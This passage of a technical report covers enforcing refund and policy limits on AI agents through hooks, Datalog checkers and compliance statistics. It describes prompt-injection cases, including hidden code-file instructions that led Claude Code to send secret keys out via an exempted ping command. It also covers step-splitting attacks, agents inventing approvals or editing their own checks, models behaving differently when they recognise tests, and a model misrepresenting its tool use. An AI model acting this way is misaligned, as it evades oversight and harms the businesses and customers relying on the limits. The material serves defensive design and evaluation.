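A written rule alone can't produce that zero, but the software produces it whatever the model's scores are. Any complete output has the permitted form.

Constrained decoding can produce a correctly formatted request with the wrong content. Suppose the agent is about to request $620 and has written "62" so far. It gives "0" a probability of 97% and the closing bracket 3%. Since 620 is over the limit, the software removes the "0", and the bracket's probability rises to 100%. The agent then requests $62, a valid refund but the wrong amount. A better format would let the agent choose between a refund and an escalation at the start, but the model would still make that choice. Constrained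 decoding also can't check whether the order exists or whether the agent has already refunded it. And if the model reaches its length limit, the output may be cut off.

### Blocking the tool call

Code can also check a request after the model has written it but before it is carried out. A permission rule allows or denies a tool, or certain uses of it, regardless of the agent's reasons. The shop could deny its agent the refund tool, but then the agent couldn't pay small refunds either. A hook is a small program that can check the details of a request. When the agent requests a refund, the software pauses and passes the request to the hook, and the refund tool runs only if the hook approves. The agent can try again with a different request, but it can't skip the hook.

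Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested checks of this kind in a simulated airline. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, so an agent could cancel a booking that the policy protected. Without checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left wrong data and produced no error message. Four small checks, which read the request and the current records before each change, raised the share of tasks the model completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from almost zero to 21 percentage points.

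Nearly all of the improvement came from a check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 requests and was right every time. Another check was right for only 5% of the requests it blocked. A program always gives the same answer to the same request, but a badly written one can be wrong nearly every time. The checks also let a request through if they crashed, which would be a poor choice for payments.

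A check like this suits rules that a program can apply using the request and the current records. The checks added little in a retail version of the test, where the tools already enforced their own rules. The shop's simplest option may therefore be to build the limit into the payment tool itself.

### The refund limit as a formal rule

Some violations only become visible over several actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a set of attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time by dividing a forbidden act into steps that each look harmless. A checker needs a record of earlier actions to catch such violations.

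*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called FORGE that keeps such a record. It stores messages, tool calls and results, along with which of them could have influenced which. Before an action takes effect, FORGE tests it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Each rule states a conclusion and the conditions for it, and evaluating the rules always ends in one definite answer.

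Here is the shop's refund limit in simplified Datalog:

```
Allow(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
    order = tool_arg(a, "order_id"),
    amount = tool_arg(a, "amount"),
    amount > 0,
    RefundedSoFar(order, paid),
    paid + amount <= 500.

Allow(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
    order = tool_arg(a, "order_id"),
    amount = tool_arg(a, "amount"),
    ManagerApproved(order, amount).
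```

The first rule allows a refund if the amount is positive and the total for the order stays within $500. The second allows a larger amount if a manager has approved it for that order. The shop sets FORGE to deny any refund that neither rule allows.

If the agent requests $620 for the laptop, FORGE blocks the payment because the total would be over the limit and no manager has approved it. If the agent tries two payments of $310, the first goes through, but FORGE blocks the second because it would bring the total to $620. The conditions don't include the customer's messages or the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive story can change what the agent requests but not what FORGE allows.

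The default matters because Datalog treats anything missing from its records as false. Suppose the shop had allowed refunds by default and written a rule to deny any that took the total above $500. If an order had no total on record, that rule would not apply, and a $5,000 refund would go through. Palumbo and colleagues had to close a similar gap, in which an action with no destination would have passed a check on destinations.

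Researchers compared agents with and without FORGE on several tasks. The agents without it still had the rules or a defensive prompt in their context.

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety research, 15 runs | Unauthorised database queries | 40 | 0 |
| Confidential files, 5 attacks | Attacks that got secrets out | 5 | 0 |
| Airline service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
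| Retail service | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test | Attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, no attack | Tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo, under attack | Tasks completed | 72.5% | 63.8% |

In customer service, enforcement slightly increased the number of completed tasks, because a blocked agent often corrected itself. In AgentDojo, it reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter. The difference probably comes from the rules. The airline's rules mostly concern bookings, payments and what the customer has asked for. The AgentDojo rules are meant to determine whether the user wanted an action after the agent has read untrusted text, and they also stop many legitimate actions. Under a stricter policy, which blocked consequential actions once the agent had read any untrusted text, agents completed only 33.2% of tasks. The check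 itself added very little delay, with a median of less than a millisecond in the airline test.

### What the guarantee depends on

Palumbo and colleagues base their guarantee on two invariants, conditions that must hold throughout a run. The first, complete mediation, requires FORGE to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect. The second, faithful observation, requires that the facts FORGE uses correctly describe the actions, events and people. The formal rules must also match what the company intended, and FORGE can't check whether they do.

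The AgentDojo results show what happens when the first condition is not met. The 0.9% includes attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark still counted. The attacks that worked, about 0.2%, all made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final reply. FORGE checked tool calls but not replies, so it could not stop them. The shop would have a similar gap if its agent could also issue gift cards or send bank transfers, because the rule above covers only the refund tool.

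*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real case in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through ping, a simple network command. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted ping. The paper also requires that the agent be unable to tamper with the checker. If the shop's agent could edit the file that defines its hooks, it could remove the refund limit.

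Even a check that covers every payment can rely on wrong information. If two agents handle the same order at once, both may find no earlier refund, and each may pay $310. The payment system can prevent this by locking the order until it has recorded the first payment. An agent can also invent an approval, as happened in Lee and colleagues' tests, so approvals should come from the manager's own login and never from a field the agent can fill in.

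When a checker relies on facts supplied by another model, that model's errors can make the checker's verdict wrong. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example in which a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message contains company secrets and a 25% chance that another does. A checker that ignores anything below 50% would let the agent send both to an outside service. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper limit on the overall risk without assuming independence, and block the action if the limit is too high. This gives a statistical bound instead of a guarantee by construction, and it assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier fail more often than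 it did in testing.

Turning a written policy into formal rules can also introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) also convert policy documents into code that guards each tool, and they call their results preliminary.

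Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline's policy into Datalog five times, and revised each version until it agreed with a judge model on every decision in a set of recorded runs. With these versions, agents completed between 67% and 100% of new tasks. Nearly all the failures came from one mistake. The airline requires an accepted reason, such as illness, only when a customer relies on travel insurance to cancel, but the translated rules required one for every cancellation. In the recorded run that the researchers examined, all three attempted cancellations deserved refusal, so even a rule that refused every cancellation would have agreed with the judge on them.

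The shop's rule could have the opposite fault. It limits refunds to $500 per order, so a customer with two orders could receive $1,000 without a manager's approval. The rule would be working as written, and only someone who knows what the shop intended could say whether this is an error.

### Rules that a program can't decide

Many rules in a real policy concern what a text means. For example, a program can't check whether a reply is respectful by looking in the shop's records.

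| Rule | What a program can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at most $500 per order without approval | The total in the payment records | Nothing, if the records are right |
| Open only this customer's orders | Whether the customer's ID matches the order | Someone using another person's login |
| State the case number | Whether the right number appears in the reply | Nothing important |
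| Recommend no products | Whether the reply names a product | Recommendations that name no product |
| Be respectful | Whether the reply contains insults from a list | Sarcasm, or a cold answer to a bereaved customer |
| Don't give misleading advice | Whether prices and dates match the records | True statements that leave out something important |

A stricter program doesn't solve the problem in the lower rows. If it blocks every reply that names a product, customers can't get an answer about the laptop they already bought. The shop could ask a model to judge whether replies follow these rules, but the verdict would be probabilistic even if a program acts on it automatically.

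FORGE allows rules of this mixed kind. In one case study, an assistant could tell a manager when its user was free but not why the user was busy. Its first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and stress about a failed sales pitch. A language model detected the private details, FORGE blocked the draft, and the second version gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the language model could miss a cleverly worded detail, which would breach privacy. In the same system, a client could see data about an unreleased product only if the record contained a vice-president's approval, and rewording the reply could not get around that rule.

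### Replacing a failed reply with a template

If a program can check a rule about text, the shop can guarantee that every reply follows it. The software checks each reply from the model and, if the reply fails, sends a fixed template known to pass instead. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) applied this pattern to industrial monitoring. Conventional programs decide why a sensor reading looks wrong, and a language model only explains the decision to the operator.

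Each explanation has to pass six checks. It must have the right format, name the cause that the programs decided on, and contain no number that is missing from the evidence. It must also recommend a suitable next step, avoid asserting a different cause, and stay within 80 words. If *r* is the model's reply, *F* the facts of the case and *T*(*F*) the template filled in with those facts, the operator receives

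*E*(*F*, *r*) = *r* if *r* passes all six checks, and *T*(*F*) otherwise.

The template passes all six checks by design, and Klymenko tested this for every possible cause. The operator's text therefore passes them whatever the model writes. The software also uses the template if the model doesn't respond, and did so within 10.3 seconds in tests of a failing model server.

The models rarely needed the template, since 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed and the other four only lacked a closing bracket. But Klymenko read 50 of the accepted explanations and judged that four misdescribed the evidence. Other explanations used a real number for the wrong thing, giving the 40 seconds that the programs took to decide as the length of a fault. In the 26 cases where the programs had chosen the wrong cause, every accepted explanation repeated that cause, because the checks required agreement with the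 decision.

The shop could divide the work in the same way. The payment program decides whether to refund or escalate, and the model writes the message. Another program checks that the message states the decision, the right amount and the case number. If the message fails, the customer receives a filled-in template instead, such as "Your request for a refund of $620 needs a manager's approval. Your case number is 4471." The all-rules rate for those checks is then 100%, however many there are, as long as one template can satisfy them all and every message passes through the checking program.

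The pattern also helps a little to prevent disrespectful replies and misleading advice, since staff can review a template's wording in advance. But the template replaces only the replies that fail a check, and no program can reliably recognise a disrespectful reply. To guarantee that customers see only wording its staff have approved, the shop would have to send a template every time instead of a reply written by the model.

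## How much testing does a claimed compliance rate need?

A payment program can enforce the $500 limit exactly, but the shop still relies on the model for rules such as not recommending products. For those rules, a vendor can offer only a compliance rate measured in tests. If the vendor claims that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses, the number of tests matters as much as the result.

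### Clean trials and the rule of three

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true violation rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

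| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per day at that rate, with a million responses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 20 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true violation rate may be far below the bound, and it has to be for the vendor to have a good chance of passing the test. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, would complete 3,000 trials without a violation only 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of no violations, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

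A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1% claim. If the vendor rewrites the prompt after a failure, it has a new system and has to start counting again. Keeping the earlier clean trials and leaving out the failure would invalidate the bound.

Measuring a low failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is low. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million trials.

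### Fifty rules at once

Suppose the agent has 50 rules, and the shop wants at most a 0.1% chance that a response breaks any of them. By the union bound, the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual rules. Splitting the 0.1% equally allows each rule a 0.002% chance of violation, or 1 in 50,000. By the rule of three, the shop then needs 150,000 trials without a violation for each rule, or 7.5 million in total if each trial tests only one rule.

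The union bound holds whether or not the failures are related. If they tend to occur in the same responses, the chance of at least one violation is lower than the sum of the individual failure rates.

Even 7.5 million trials don't give 95% confidence in the overall claim, because each of the 50 bounds has its own chance of being wrong. The shop can fix this by allowing each bound only a 0.1% chance of error. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 6.9, and the shop needs about 345,000 clean trials per rule.

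The shop could do much less testing by drawing 3,000 realistic chats and checking all 50 rules in each one. If it finds no violations, it has a 0.1% bound on the chance that a chat breaks any rule, without using the union bound. But this bound applies to the average over all chats, so it provides little evidence about rare situations. If 1% of chats involve a refund above $500, the sample contains about 30 of them, and the bound for those chats is about 10%. The shop could use this test for most of its rules and run separate tests for the few whose violation would be serious.

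### Repeats and variants

The rule of three requires independent trials, and test sets often contain related ones. A tester who runs 300 prompts ten times each gets 3,000 responses. But if every prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

A similar problem arises when test questions are related, for example because several concern the same text. Kutomanov cites a 2024 analysis which found that the correct standard error can then be about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so at that ratio 3,000 related questions are worth only about 330 independent ones.

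Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of repeats and variants separately in *Humanity's First Exam*. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Its estimated chance of getting the same question right four times in a row was 97.5%, compared with 91.5% if the tries were independent. It therefore got almost every question either right every time or wrong every time, so repeating a question revealed little. Variants revealed more, because among the top 12 models, failing one variant of a question only weakly predicted failing its other variants (correlations of 0.09 to 0.20). A tester with a limited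 budget will therefore usually learn more from new prompts than from repeats, though weaker models were less consistent from one try to the next.

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average success rate fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

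These results show that a high score on single tries can hide whole types of request that a model doesn't handle reliably. They don't predict how well an agent will follow a refund policy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found a similar pattern with written instructions. They used a language model to write nine variants of each of the 541 tasks that Zhou and colleagues had published in 2023. Three rephrased the task, three added an unrelated instruction, and three changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

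GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original tasks, but passed all ten versions of only 78.4% of them. This relative drop of 18.3% was the smallest among the 46 models tested. The largest was 61.8%, for a very small model. The models mostly ran without random sampling, so random token choice can't explain much of the inconsistency.

A model is more likely to fail at least once on ten versions of a request than on one, so the drop doesn't mean that the variants were harder. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. A vendor who reports 95.9% and a critic who reports 78.4% could both be right. The shop needs the single-try rate to estimate the number of violations, and the consistency rate to judge whether it can trust the agent with a particular type of request.

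### When the model or the inputs change

A test result applies only to the model and settings tested, and the model behind a service can change. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select their questions but couldn't include it in the final comparison, because Google had withdrawn it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of question families at its highest reasoning setting, but only 74.3% at its lowest. A shop that switched to a cheaper setting after testing could no longer rely on the result.

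The test inputs also have to resemble real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test built from real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

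*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 was expected to use a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, not from changes in what users asked. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

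For GPT-5.4, the simulation also worked only about as well overall as assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. But it gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a shop replacing its model would care most about such changes. The study left out business accounts and traffic from companies that build on OpenAI's models, so the shop would have to repeat the simulation with its own chats.

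Realistic inputs also help because models can often recognise an artificial test. GPT-5.2 classified real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and simulated ones 5.1% of the time, but it identified traditional tests almost every time. If a model follows rules more carefully when it recognises a test, even millions of trials without a violation could give an upper bound on the violation rate that is too low.

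### People who search for failures

An average rate is of little use against someone looking for the exceptions. The agent might break its refund limit in 1 of every 100,000 requests, with every violation caused by one odd phrase that always works. Ordinary customers will almost never use that phrase, but a fraudster who discovers it can use it every time and pass it on to others.

Failures do cluster in this way, at least in arithmetic. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on school maths problems built from templates, changing the names and numbers. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. A test set without that fraction would have missed most of these failures, and someone who knew about it could have caused them deliberately.

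The shop needs to measure attackers' success rate per person rather than per attempt, because persistent people succeed far more often than the rate per attempt suggests, as Guo and colleagues' paid attackers did. A trial could be one skilled person spending a week trying to get a forbidden refund. If 300 such people tried independently and all failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the success rate per attacker. The test would be expensive, and its result would apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

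### Errors in scoring

The calculations so far assume that the tester notices every violation. Rules about text are often scored by a judge model, which can miss many violations. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with exact program checks on the same benchmark they had used to study rule counts. With ten instructions, GPT-4o judged that 65.7% of responses followed all of them, but the program checks found that only 21.3% did. With five instructions, the figures were 81.5% and 57.4%.

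From these numbers, the judge must have passed at least 56% of the responses that broke a rule. If a judge catches only a share *s* of violations and reports none in *n* responses, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the violation rate of 3/(*ns*) instead of 3/*n*. With a judge that catches 44%, 3,000 clean verdicts give a bound of 0.23% instead of 0.1%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may do much better. A tester can estimate *s* by mixing known violations into the test and counting how many the judge catches.

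Judges can also report violations that didn't happen. Kelly and colleagues had another model audit the answers their judge had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. The flagged answers made up 0.3% of all responses, which hardly affects a score of 97%. But for an agent that breaks a rule in 0.1% of responses, false alarms at that rate would outnumber real violations by three to one, so a person would have to review every reported violation. The audit didn't cover answers the judge had marked right, so it could not find failures the judge had missed.

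The payment records solve most of these problems for the refund limit, but not for a rule about being respectful. Human reviewers can replace the judge, but they also make mistakes and can't read 150,000 chats for each rule.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate very low failure rates without millions of ordinary trials. All of them replace some of those trials with assumptions.

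Kim and colleagues use importance sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often and then corrects for the imbalance. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability of input *z* in ordinary use, *Q*(*z*) its probability in the test, and *f*(*z*) equal 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate is the average of

*f*(*z*) × *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)

over inputs drawn from *Q*. For example, if a fraction appears in 1% of ordinary problems and 50% of test problems, each failure on it counts as only one fiftieth of a failure.

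The program finds a suitable *Q* in ten rounds. Each round, it draws some problems, records which ones the model gets wrong, and makes the names and numbers in those problems more likely in the next round. It also mixes in some ordinary problems so that it doesn't exclude any input completely. In the best case, this gave the same precision as ordinary sampling with 156 times fewer trials. Most reductions were much smaller, though usually more than twofold, and there was almost no reduction when failures were common or widely spread.

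The shop could build similar templates for refund requests, varying the amount, product, language and the customer's claims of approval. It would also need to know how common each combination is among real customers. The estimate would not include failures caused by something outside the templates, such as an unusual phrase in an order note.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rare failures through a series of more common events. They studied how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they estimated the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens like this:

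1. They ran 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping only changes that still led to at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth now had at least 8,118.
4. They repeated it once more from 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000.

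Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.03%. The whole procedure used 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling of that many responses would produce, on average, only one that long.

This method needs a scale of how close each response comes to failure. Length provides one, but a refund is either allowed or forbidden, so the shop would need a graded measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the forbidden payment. The prompts were also token strings produced with the help of a small model, and don't resemble customers' messages. Using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in real use. They checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases and don't claim the same accuracy for much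 rarer events.

Earlier, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to forecast failures that would appear only with many more queries than they tested. A query that causes no failure in a test can still have a small chance of causing one. They measured this chance for each query and extended the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of queries.

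As a simplified example, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 refund requests each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a violation, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of this chance by the same factor. Here the base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. The next values are about −2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The shop should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to have about a 1.7% chance of causing a violation, although no request in its test came close to that.

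When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is useful as a warning, but a factor of ten is the difference between 20 violations a day and 200. Across all test sizes, about a third of these forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source, that attackers don't adapt to the model, and that the trend continues beyond the data. It also needs either the model's token probabilities or many runs of each query.

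The estimators need testing against known answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for the probability of particular output tokens, and finds that one method's overestimates are largest when the event is rarest. An overestimate is safer for the shop than an underestimate, but it could lead the shop to reject an agent that is good enough.

### What safety engineers require

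Engineers already promise to keep rare failures below numerical limits. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting off the fuel to an overheating boiler. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the least demanding level requires fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and each higher level allows a tenth as many.

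The standard is a useful comparison, although a forbidden refund is not a safety hazard in this sense. A shop with 200,000 requests above $500 a year gets about 23 an hour. Even the standard's lowest level would require fewer than 1 forbidden refund per 100,000 hours, so the agent could fail in at most about 1 in 2.3 million of these requests. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take nearly 7 million trials without a forbidden refund.

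Engineers don't usually establish such figures by testing the whole finished system. For hardware, they combine the known failure rates of components and account for backups and regular inspections. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults come from mistakes in specification or design, so the standard relies mainly on strict development methods, including traceable requirements, reviews and controlled changes. It also describes statistical testing of existing software, under conditions much like those the rule of three requires.

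| Condition | A refund limit in the model's context | A refund limit in the payment program |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has a precise definition | Yes, though not for rules such as being respectful | Yes |
| Test inputs resemble real ones | Only if the shop samples its own traffic and customers don't change their behaviour | Easier, because the check uses only a few fields |
| Trials are independent | Partly, if the tester uses many different prompts | Partly, but engineers can also inspect the logic |
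| The tester detects every failure | Yes, from the payment records | Yes, from the payment records |
| The system stays the same after testing | Only if the shop can fix the model version and settings | Yes, if the shop controls the code |
| Engineers can trace the requirement through the design | No, because the behaviour depends on billions of trained weights | Yes |

A language model can meet some of these conditions, especially if the shop runs a fixed open model and tests a clearly defined rule. The last condition is the hardest because, while an engineer can read the line of code that compares a payment with $500, nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and show that the model will apply the limit to every request.

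Safety engineers often put a simple, separate protection system around a complicated controller, then ask how often the controller will need the protection and how often the protection will fail. For example, if the agent attempts 1% of the forbidden refunds requested, and the payment program wrongly allows 1 in 100,000 of those attempts, about 1 in 10 million forbidden requests leads to a payment. The shop can support the 1% figure with a few hundred tests of the agent and concentrate its inspection on the small payment program. As with a checking model, the true rate could be far higher if one error, such as a wrong entry in the order records, misleads both the agent and the program.

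## What can vendors claim and regulators require?

A shop that buys its support agent from a vendor can rarely inspect the model or repeat the vendor's tests, so it depends on what the vendor tells it. Anthropic writes in its June 2026 guide that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that absolutely must not happen, and that a real guardrail has to be deterministic. It directs customers to hooks, permissions and managed settings. An administrator installs managed settings, individual users can't override them, and Anthropic describes them as the only way to enforce a deterministic rule across a whole organisation.

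The word "hook" can still mislead a buyer. Claude Code offers five types of hook, and the software always triggers a hook when its event occurs. Three types run deterministically, like a script that compares the refund with $500. The other two use a model to decide. A vendor that used one of those could truthfully say that a hook reviews every refund, even though the model might approve a forbidden one.

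Other vendors are similarly cautious about written rules and test results. Cursor tells customers not to make AI guidance their only security control, and OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability.

### The UK's advice on prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, takes a similar view of attacks. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, one of its technical directors, compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form field, such as the surname box, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as a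 command.

A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C describes training a model to rank its instructions, or marking some text as data, as imposing that distinction on a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when somebody without its powers tricks it into using them on their behalf. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, and that developers should limit the damage a confused model can do. They should assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the agent can call. One simple approach, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X, is to reduce a model's powers to those of the person whose text it processes. After reading a customer's email, the shop's agent would then have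 only a customer's powers. It could still submit a refund request, as any customer can, which the payment program would approve or reject.

David C also recommends methods that only lower the odds of a successful attack, including Microsoft's techniques for marking outside text as data. For safer designs, David C refers readers to 2025 work by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, but warns buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection. The argument is based on how the models work, without measurements of how often attacks succeed, and it has little bearing on an agent that just fails to state a case number.

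### Four kinds of claim

Vendors can describe the same refund limit in very different ways. The table runs from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent cannot refund more than $500 on an order" | An inspection showing that every way to move money passes through the check, that the agent can't change the check, and that the payment records are right | The limit covers the refund tool, but the agent can also issue gift cards |
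| "Software blocks a refund when the order's total would exceed $500" | The code of the check, with tests that include missing records and crashes | The "software" asks a model for its verdict |
| "The agent broke the limit in fewer than 0.1% of tests under these conditions" | The number of tests and violations, the source of the inputs, the scoring method, the model version, the prompt and the settings | The vendor ran only 300 tests |
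| "We have instructed the agent not to refund more than $500" | The prompt, and logs showing that it reached the model | An advertisement shortens this to "never refunds more than $500" |

Readers can easily mistake a claim about a vendor's tests for a claim about its customers' requests. A vendor that ran 300 tests without a violation can truthfully write that fewer than 0.1% of its tests failed. But to claim that the agent will break the limit in fewer than 0.1% of customers' requests, the vendor would need about 3,000 tests without a violation, and some reason to expect those requests to resemble the tests.

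For some rules, vendors can't justify the stronger claims. No program can reliably recognise a disrespectful reply, so for a rule against disrespect, the best a vendor can honestly offer is a well-documented test result. "Follows your policies" could mean any of the claims in the table, so a buyer can reasonably ask the vendor which one it is making.

### Two accuracy figures that regulators challenged

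US authorities have acted against two vendors over the evidence for their accuracy figures, though neither case involved rules in a prompt.

Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to an analysis by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company advertised an accuracy of over 98% across all types of text. The FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing material. In tests on non-academic text written by AI, it was right about 53% of the time, close to chance. A figure near 98% might have been correct for academic essays. A vendor that tests its agent on short English chats and then advertises the result for every conversation would make the same kind of error.

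The FTC says its final order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the order to 28 August 2025. In its earlier analysis, the FTC explained that the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. The order covers only products that detect AI content, but the same standard would suit claims about how well a model follows rules. Quantity would mean enough trials, quality would include the choice of inputs and the scoring, and timeliness would rule out figures for a model that the vendor has since replaced.

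Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and described its accuracy metrics as likely inaccurate. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated the rate accurately. The announcement doesn't give a corrected rate, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the figure was wrong, or by how much.

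By the rule of three, Pieces would need 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If it found one, it would need about 474,000. Somebody would also have to compare every summary with the patient's record, which at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours for 300,000 summaries.

The vendor also has to define what it counts. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% as well as the "severe" rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions to know whether the rates measure different things. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Similarly, buyers can't interpret a claim of "99%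 compliance" unless the vendor says whether it counted single rules or whole responses.

Both companies settled, so no court decided whether their figures were deceptive. Regulators had challenged the figures under ordinary law against misleading advertising, without any special rules for AI.

### When the agent promises what the software would block

A program that blocks an agent's payments doesn't stop the agent from promising one. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Its answer linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

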